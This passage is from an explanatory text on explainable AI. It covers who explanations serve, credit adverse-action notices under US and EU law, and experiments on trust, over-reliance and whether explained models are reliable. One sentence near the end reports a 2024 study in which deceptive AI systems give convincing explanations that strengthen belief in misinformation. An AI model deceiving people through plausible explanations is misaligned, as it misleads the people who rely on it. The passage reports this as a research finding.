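| Audience | Question | Form of answer | Metric |
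|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Where does the model go wrong, and what should we change? | Patterns across many cases, with access to the model | Share of planted faults they find; accuracy on new data after the repair |
| Professionals who receive a system's advice | Should I follow this advice in this case? | Reasons for this output, and how well the system does on similar cases | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong advice |
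| People subject to a decision | Why did I get this result, is it correct, and what would change it? | A few reasons in plain language, the data used and someone to contact | Share of errors in their records that they find; share who succeed after acting on the reasons |
| Auditors and regulators | Does the system follow the rules in all cases? | Records, results by group and the ability to run the model | Share of planted violations they find, and how often they raise a false alarm |

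A strange explanation can be the most useful kind for developers. The words "Posting" and "Host" did little to justify the newsgroup classifier's output, but they suggested that it was relying on message headers. A developer could delete the headers, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on messages from another source. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation could hide the source of an error and lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

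A professional such as a doctor has to decide whether to follow the advice, so the obvious metric is how many decisions she gets right. But the total can hide a problem. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Rejects wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 74 | 8 | 82 |
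| Advice with explanations | 79 | 4 | 83 |

The explanations raise the total by one, but the doctor now catches half as many of the system's mistakes. If those mistakes are missed tumours, the hospital might be better off without the explanations. Counting how often she follows the advice would be even more misleading, because that figure rises from 86 cases to 95, which looks like a success.

People subject to a decision have several questions, and the best answer to one may not help with another. An applicant needs to know whether a refusal rested on something false or unlawful if she wants to contest it, and what to change if she wants a different result next time. Her age might have had the largest effect on the decision, but she can't change it.

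A single explanation is of little use to an auditor. To find out whether a lender's model treats married and unmarried applicants alike, she has to compare many cases, or change only the marital status on a set of applications and run the model again.

### Tests with and without people

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A lender could test its refusal letters at any of them:

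| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The real audience, doing the real task | Send refused applicants different versions of the letter, and count how many correct an error or later get a loan |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Show volunteers a letter to an invented applicant, and ask which change would get her approved |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Have a program change the factors in the letter, and check whether the model then approves the application |

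The first level is the most informative but the slowest, since the lender might have to wait a year to see who reapplies. Volunteers can finish the second in an afternoon, but they know only what the researchers tell them about an invented applicant. A real applicant may recognise that a missed payment on her record isn't hers.

Almost all the metrics in the earlier sections are functionally grounded, including comprehensiveness, infidelity and loss recovered. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test is too, because language models made the predictions instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the formal measure is a good substitute, or when such experiments would be unethical. Without evidence from experiments with people, a lender doesn't know whether a better infidelity score would help any applicant.

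### Six kinds of explanation

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, takes a broader view of what counts as an explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types. For a refused applicant, they would answer roughly these questions:

- Rationale: why did the lender refuse me?
- Responsibility: who runs the system, and who can review the decision?
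- Data: what information about me did the lender use, and where did it come from?
- Fairness: did the lender treat me like similar applicants?
- Safety and performance: how accurate, secure and robust is the system?
- Impact: how might the system affect me and society?

The ICO describes six types of explanation. Each has a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome-based part, about a particular decision. The ICO says that staff, affected people and auditors need different levels of detail, and that an organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six types.

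Faithfulness metrics test only the rationale, mostly for individual decisions. An applicant could receive perfectly faithful reasons and still have no way to get a human review. Of the six types of explanation, only safety and performance deals directly with reliability, and a lender has to provide it by testing the system rather than by running SHAP on more decisions.

An applicant may also find mistakes more easily from the data explanation than from the rationale. If a letter shows that she uses 90% of her card limit and she knows it is 30%, she can spot the error even if utilisation isn't one of the lender's main reasons.

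### What a US creditor has to disclose

US law concentrates on the rationale. The duty to give accurate principal reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though creditors can instead tell applicants that they may ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, publishes the official interpretation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds some detail for a creditor that uses a scoring system:

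- The creditor can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. "Age of automobile" is the example.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

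If a creditor used a credit score in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant a list of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are among them. The CFPB says this list can't replace the reasons for the creditor's own decision.

The CFPB describes two ways for a creditor to select the reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then name the factors on which she fell furthest short. The CFPB also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

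This is simple if the model adds up a separate score for each factor. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from this case. If factor *k* has a weight *b*, its contribution to the gap between a refused applicant and an approved one is

*b* × (refused applicant's value − approved applicant's value)

When factors interact, their effects can't be separated like this. Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, therefore use the Baseline Shapley method introduced earlier to divide the gap among the factors. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares. They reject explainers like LIME because the two applicants may be too far apart for a single local approximation to fit both.

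### One applicant, several notices

In the credit model, the creditor refuses anyone with more than 6 points. A two-reason notice based on Baseline Shapley would list past delinquency and many inquiries.

That assumes a reference applicant with none of the four risk factors. A different reference can change the reasons, as an earlier example showed, and so can a different scale. Nair and colleagues say that their method works with any reference point, and discuss several:

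- A profile with very favourable values is a common choice, though they think a median may be more reasonable.
- The closest point at which the model would approve the application shows the smallest change the applicant would need to make. But lenders only estimate this boundary from data, and they may struggle to justify using a different reference for each customer.
- The lender can also look for the closest such point while changing only the factors that an applicant can realistically improve.

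A lender can use several references as well. *r* is a reference applicant, *w*(*r*) is the weight the lender gives to that reference, and *φ*(*r*) is a factor's Shapley contribution when the refused applicant is compared with *r*. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the contributions:

average contribution = sum of *w*(*r*) × *φ*(*r*) over all the references

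where the weights add up to 1. This makes it possible to extend the CFPB's two methods to a model with interactions. The table assumes that all combinations of factors are equally common and that the base is −6:

| Comparison | Short history | High utilisation | Past delinquency | Many inquiries | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no risk factors, in log-odds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | delinquency, inquiries |
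| Same applicant, in percentage points of default probability | 26.4 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 19.6 | history, utilisation |
| Applicants who only just passed, in log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | history, utilisation |
| All applicants, in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | three-way tie |

The third row is easy to check by hand. The highest score that still passes is 5.5, and three combinations have it. All three include a past delinquency and many inquiries, so those two factors can't explain why the refused applicant did worse, and each gets 0. The remaining 4 points are for having a short history combined with high utilisation. If the reference applicant has neither, each factor gets 2. If the reference applicant has only one, the other gets all 4. Each factor therefore averages (2 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.

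In the second row, only the scale has changed. One point changes the probability much more near the threshold than far from it, so the same factors get different shares. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, but they say their arguments also work with probabilities.

All four rows divide the chosen gap exactly for the same model and applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that, in general, an exact division doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference. The two methods the CFPB describes also give different results here, which makes it hard to decide whether a third method is "substantially similar".

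Lenders usually group related data into one factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large contribution from a group of card data doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Suppose an applicant owes $4,500 and a clerk has recorded her $15,000 limit as $5,000. The lender sees 90% utilisation instead of the correct 30%. A notice that mentioned only "credit card accounts" wouldn't tell her to check the limit.

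### Which purposes the notice serves

Shanklin and colleagues identify two main purposes for these notices in the law's history. The first is to discourage creditors from discriminating by making them state their reasons. The second is to tell applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors.

A notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries partly serves the first purpose. Both factors counted against the applicant, so the lender hasn't invented an innocent reason. But the notice could miss an unlawful reason that counts only in combination with another factor. Suppose the model added its 4 points only when an applicant was both unmarried and had high utilisation. Marital status would get only 2 of those points, so it wouldn't appear in the notice, although the lender would have approved her if she had been married.

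The notice is a poor guide to improving her application. Lowering her utilisation alone would take 4 points off her score and get her approved, but correcting only one of the factors in the notice would not be enough. Correcting both would get her approved, but a missed payment might take years to drop off her record, whereas she could pay down a card balance in weeks.

The notice is no better for correcting errors, as the earlier example of wrongly recorded utilisation showed. If exactly one of the four entries on her record is wrong, only an error in her credit history or utilisation could have caused the refusal, and the notice lists neither.

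The lender could solve this by naming all four factors, which would still be within the number the CFPB considers helpful. That wouldn't work for a model with dozens of factors, and even here the applicant wouldn't know which of the four to address first.

### US law since 2025

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that creditors must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In 2023 it issued another on the proper use of its sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remained in force.

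The CFPB then amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the creditor didn't intend to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination. The US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026.

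Fair-lending organisations and two companies have challenged the amendment in court. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and that creditors must follow the amended regulation in the meantime.

A separate rule of 1 May 2026 affects auditors more than applicants. According to the CFPB, it removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to compare the reasons that different lenders give.

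The CFPB may also have restated the duty for machine-learning models. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that a circular of 5 May 2026 did so. Lenders should check this against the CFPB's own publications, but the duty applies even without the circular.

### Explanation duties in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but for years it was unclear what this meant. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same binding force as the articles.

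A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interests against hers.

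The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The applicant in the credit model might be told, "With low card utilisation, your score would have been 5.5, and we would have approved your application." She would learn more from this than from a US notice listing "delinquency" and "inquiries".

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for staff at the organisation using it, such as a lender, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the person affected by a decision ask that organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it.

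*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring, so Article 13 doesn't yet apply to them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, so the right it grants may already formally apply. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and if the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027, it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

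| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Accurate principal reasons | None |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Person the data is about | The procedure and principles actually applied | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Information for interpreting and using the output | None |
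| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for explanation quality, whether for faithfulness, coverage or how well people understand the explanation. The CFPB's remark about four reasons concerns only the length of the list. Article 13 requires providers to state how accurate their systems are, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

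Seth and Sankarapu argue that ensuring systems comply with the AI Act will be difficult without standard metrics. Such metrics could help, but a coverage threshold alone wouldn't have settled which reasons belong in the credit notice, because all four comparisons in the earlier table account for 100% of their chosen gap. A regulator would also have to specify the reference applicant, the scale and the purpose of the notice.

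### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want helpful explanations. A bank and a refused applicant have opposed interests, because she may use the explanation to challenge the decision. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in the adversarial case:

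1. An explanation helps people contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output. Different explainers make different assumptions, all of which can seem plausible.
3. The bank chooses the explainer, its settings and often the reference data, and it also shapes the model itself.
4. It can therefore pick explanations that are hard to challenge, and the applicant can't tell that it has done so.

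Bordt and colleagues illustrate step 2 with four explainers that disagreed about one person's data, much as the explainers in the diabetes example did. Other researchers have repeatedly shown that providers can also manipulate explainers. But the credit table suggests that a lender wouldn't need to, since it could choose a convenient reference or scale and still report a correct calculation.

An outside examiner who sees only a decision and its explanation can check little more than whether the two are consistent. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can run the model would do better to test its decisions directly, in which case she hardly needs the explanations.

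This argument is strong on the lender's opportunity and motive, but it doesn't show how often lenders act on them. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that people have more reason to explain honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. A lender may deal with an applicant only once, but it will face the same regulator for years. The regulator could also require lenders to fix their explainer, reference, scale and number of reasons in advance. A lender then couldn't pick a different row of the table for each applicant, though it could still choose the row that suited it best overall.

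Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give the lender any discretion, it should forbid black boxes and favour interpretable models. An interpretable model would help applicants who were allowed to see it, because they could work out what to change. But it wouldn't settle what to put in a short notice, because even the credit model, which fits on one line, supports conflicting lists of principal reasons.

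## What explanations do to people's trust

The easiest way for a lender to find out whether its explanations are any good is to ask the people who receive them, and many researchers do the same. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, which found that much of the literature evaluates explanations through questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks people whether an explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete.

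Satisfaction questionnaires measure people's reactions to explanations. A loan applicant can say whether an explanation seems complete, but she can't see the model, so she doesn't know what the explanation leaves out. If the lender switched to a worse model and kept sending similar letters, its satisfaction score might not change. Questionnaires about trust have the same limit.

### Warranted trust

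Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust in a system "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They also argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as predict correctly or treat all races alike. They call this a contract, and they consider a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

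Suppose that doctors trust a diagnostic program because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets may produce both better interfaces and better models, so the program may well deserve their trust. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would be just as strong if the model were bad. Jacovi and Miller propose a test for this:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by handicapping the model or improving its predictions.
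3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes with the model's accuracy, the more of it was warranted. Suppose people give a model that is right 90% of the time an average trust rating of 5.5 out of 7. If the rating drops to 3 when the model is right only 60% of the time, much of the trust was warranted, but if it drops only to 5.4, hardly any was. A single survey of the more accurate model would have given 5.5 in both cases. Newen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify that trust exactly matches trustworthiness, so they test the weaker requirement that people trust good models more than bad ones.

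Explanations can help make trust warranted, but Jacovi and Miller say that a person has to understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning has to match her idea of good reasoning. A layperson may find a small decision tree for a difficult medical question easy to read, but she can't gain warranted trust from reading it if she doesn't know what good reasoning about the question looks like. She could still gain it from the model's record on test cases similar to hers.

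### Appropriate reliance

Many researchers study what people do with a system's advice rather than how they feel about it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes reliance as appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and corrects wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

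Trust can rise while decisions get worse. In this invented example, a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that gives the right advice on 70 of them:

| | Trust rating (out of 7) | Follows right advice (of 70) | Follows wrong advice (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 4.6 | 60 | 12 | 60 + 18 = 78 |
| Advice with explanations | 5.8 | 65 | 24 | 65 + 6 = 71 |

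With explanations, the officer follows right advice five more times and wrong advice twelve more times, so she makes seven fewer correct decisions. Her over-reliance doubles from 40% to 80%. She does barely better than the system would alone, yet a survey would show that the explanations had increased her trust.

More correct decisions don't always mean that people are relying on the system appropriately either, as with the doctor in the earlier example, who caught fewer of the system's mistakes.

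### The correlation between explainability and trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) report a meta-analysis of 90 studies. They searched three databases, found 1,305 records from 2017 to 2024, and kept the studies that met their criteria, which included reporting the necessary statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

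Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other. Here it is 0.196² ≈ 0.04, so only about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a person whose system is more explainable than the median has about a 56% chance of having above-median trust in it, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

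Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. "Weak" fits the scale they cite, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3.

The narrow confidence interval applies to the average, and the results of individual studies varied much more. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance between studies at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. This implies that the true correlation in a particular setting could range from about 0 to 0.4. Some of this variation is unsurprising because the studies covered very different things. For example, 30 used methods such as SHAP and LIME, while 25 used models that are interpretable by design.

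Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. If a questionnaire also asks people to rate the system's explanations, those who generally like the system may give high ratings for both trust and explanations. The two ratings would then be correlated even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

The result isn't evidence of whether the systems were trustworthy, because neither quantity measures how well they worked. Even if the correlation were 1, people would trust a bad system as much as a good one that was equally explainable.

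### Explanations without content

People are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one like "May I go first, because I need to go first?" Psychologists call such empty reasons placebic, after placebos. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether placebic explanations from software could similarly affect trust. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got placebic explanations and one got real ones. People trusted the prototype about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. With only about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and Eiband and colleagues present the result cautiously.

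Shymanski and colleagues measured both satisfaction and learning in a larger experiment with 189 people. Participants chose the age at which invented people should claim their US Social Security pensions to get the highest total payout. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group got nothing else, another got placebic explanations, and the third got explanations with useful information about the rules. All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations, for a bonus that shrank with each year their answer was off.

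The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Its average error was also smaller than that of the group without explanations, but the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). It earned significantly higher bonuses than either group. But people rated the placebic and useful explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown which ones taught people anything. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the explanations were about pension rules rather than a model's reasoning, the experiment is better evidence about satisfaction surveys than about explainers.

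The way an explanation looks can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with an image classifier. People significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they could observe how often it was right. A company that wants high trust scores therefore has a reason to prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones.

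However, plausible explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw "bogus" explanations of an AI's prediction, which were plausible but not faithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. People often have firm opinions about songs, so the result may not hold for subjects they know little about.

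Genuine explanations can reduce trust too. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its user study found that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. This was a bad result because the system was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the program did one thing rather than another, led to more trust than full ones, although people didn't consistently prefer them.

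### Explanations in joint decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all the earlier experiments where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations might simply have persuaded people to defer to the AI.

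Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of words that LIME had identified as important. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by people. The results for beer reviews were:

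| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues found that people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

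They also tried adaptive explanations, which added an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. On the logic questions, 63% of the people who saw these found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. As in the pension experiment, people's opinion of the help didn't reliably indicate how much it helped them.

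### Seeing the whole model

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they see the model itself, so replacing LIME, whose explanations may be unfaithful, with a better explainer might not solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some people saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same. The formula used just these two features for some groups and eight for others.

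The people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they would have done well on a prediction test like Mayne and colleagues'. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the formula's predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, because the formula was more accurate than the people using it.

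The more worrying result concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of its own predictions, down to the exact amount each bathroom added, but seeing it seems to have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout.

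The other two experiments support this interpretation. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any predictions, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, the effect returned, but it disappeared for people who also saw a warning that the layout was unusual. A lender could use both remedies without any explainer, by asking its staff for their own judgement first and flagging applications that look unlike the model's training data.

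These experiments tested one kind of model on one task, and the participants weren't property experts. Seeing the formula helped the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. A transparent model may therefore help a developer looking for faults more than a user making a decision.

Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust in a model, despite understanding some of its mathematics.

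### When explanations make checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. If so, people may reasonably accept the advice without checking it. An explanation should help if it makes checking much easier than working out the answer alone.

Five experiments with a total of 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

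The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Solving one that size takes a long time, whereas tracing a line is fairly quick. A written version of the route ("left, up, right, up") didn't help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

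People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. Over-reliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, so their participants may have missed more mistakes than people would with their own money at stake.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but a route through a maze is an unusual kind of explanation because it proves that the answer is right. It would prove this even if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the route afterwards, so it doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. A list of SHAP values, by contrast, may describe a credit model accurately, but a loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant would repay.

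Language models can write explanations that are easy to check and explanations that are hard to check. A user can check a worked solution to an arithmetic problem line by line, which is often easier than solving the problem. An argument for a factual claim is harder to check, because the user needs to know whether its premises are true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) warns that such systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Explanations can also mislead people without any intent to deceive. For the logic questions in their experiment, Bansal and colleagues prepared a reasonable-sounding argument for every option, so people saw a good case for the AI's recommendation even when it was wrong.

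## Whether explained systems are more reliable

Suppose a lender approves every loan application with an even application number and refuses the rest. It tells each refused applicant the reason, for example that their application number, 48,213, is odd. The explanation rate is 100%, the explanations are perfectly faithful, and anyone can use them to predict the lender's next decision. But application numbers have nothing to do with whether people repay, so the lender's decisions are no better than chance at identifying who will.

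Suppose a program finds broken wrists on X-rays and nobody knows how it does so. Over ten years at 40 hospitals, it has missed 1% of fractures, compared with 5% for radiologists working alone. Engineers retest it whenever a hospital changes its scanners. Its explanation rate is zero, but most patients would reasonably want their hospital to use it.

An explanation, even a complete one, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be reliable. Explanations can still be useful evidence. Anyone who reads the lender's explanation can see that its rule is absurd, which is a good reason to borrow elsewhere.

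### Five steps from coverage to trustworthiness

Someone who concludes that a system is trustworthy because its decisions are well covered by explanations needs an argument like this:

1. Most of the system's decisions carry an explanation.
2. The explanations are faithful.
3. Someone competent examines them.
4. That person can recognise bad grounds for a decision, and finds none.
5. If the grounds are good in the examined cases, the system will perform well in later ones.

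An explanation rate is evidence only for step 1. The even-number lender passes steps 1 and 2, but any sensible person who read its rule would reject it.

An invented example shows how much depends on the later steps. Suppose that a credit model relies on something irrelevant in 1,000 decisions a year. Of these decisions, 97% carry an explanation, half of the explanations are faithful, someone examines 2% of them, and the examiner notices the problem 30% of the time. The chance of catching the fault in any one decision is

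0.97 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.3%

If each decision were an independent chance to notice the fault, the lender would have about a 95% chance of catching it during the year, but the chances probably aren't independent. If "30%" means that three in ten examiners know enough to recognise this fault, and the lender employs one examiner, she will either notice it almost immediately or never. The chance of catching it is then about 30%, however many explanations she reads. In either case, raising the explanation rate from 97% to 100% would barely change the chance of catching the fault.

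### Good explanations of bad models

Passing steps 1 and 2 doesn't make a model good. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, show this with models that are short formulas. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a dataset, and then tested explanations of each formula:

1. A language model describes the formula in words.
2. Another language model reads only the description and tries to write the formula down.
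3. The researchers calculate both formulas for 200 inputs. The explanation passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome.
4. If the explanation fails, the process starts again with a more detailed description, up to a fifth level of detail.

They ran this 50 times for each of five datasets. *R*² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for.

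| Dataset | *R*² of the formulas | Runs that produced a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 90% |
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 80% |
| Friedman #1 | 0.70–0.79 | 62% |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 88% |
| Friedman #2 | 0.997 | 100% |

The worst formulas had the second-highest pass rate, and much better ones had the lowest. The pass rate seems to depend more on how hard a formula is to put into words than on how good it is. The formulas for Friedman #2 had three parts, while those for Friedman #1 had 12 to 17. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this separation between explanation accuracy and model quality desirable, because users get an accurate description of what the model computes whether or not the model is good. Each dataset poses a different problem, so the table can't show whether better models of the same data would be easier or harder to explain.

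Even the formula with the best fit was wrong in an important way. The true relationship for Friedman #2 is

√(*a*² + (*bc* − 1/(*bd*))²)

but the program always found *b* × *c*, which is nearly right when *bc* is large. If *a* is 100, *bc* is 10 and the last term is negligible, the true value is about 100 and the formula gives 10. A faithful explanation would correctly say that the model multiplies *b* by *c*. Only someone who knew that *a* matters would see the problem.

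### Two chest X-ray models

A preprint by Venugopal et al. (2020) compares two models on the same 611 chest X-rays, 157 of which showed consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). The researchers counted an "explainability failure" when a model correctly detected consolidation but highlighted the wrong area, and a radiologist could find no sensible reason for the highlighting. The radiologist's judgement matters because another area can also be relevant to the diagnosis. On a brain scan, for example, a model might highlight a blocked blood vessel instead of the tissue that the blockage damaged.

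| | Pneumonia detector | M.CheXNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidations detected (of 157) | 90 (57%) | 120 (76%) |
| Explainability failures among these | 2 (2.2%) | 16 (13.3%) |
| Detected with an acceptable explanation (of 157) | 88 (56%) | 104 (66%) |

The model with the better explanations missed 30 more patients. The last row, which follows from the other two, shows that M.CheXNeXt also detected more cases with an acceptable explanation. The failure ratio doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the patients a model missed, so a model that detected a single case and highlighted the right spot would have a perfect ratio.

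A comparison of two models can't establish a general pattern. The preprint also doesn't report how often each model raised a false alarm, which a hospital would need to know before choosing one. The comparison of explanations may be unfair, since the pneumonia detector was built to draw boxes around abnormal areas, while the researchers had to convert M.CheXNeXt's heat maps into boxes.

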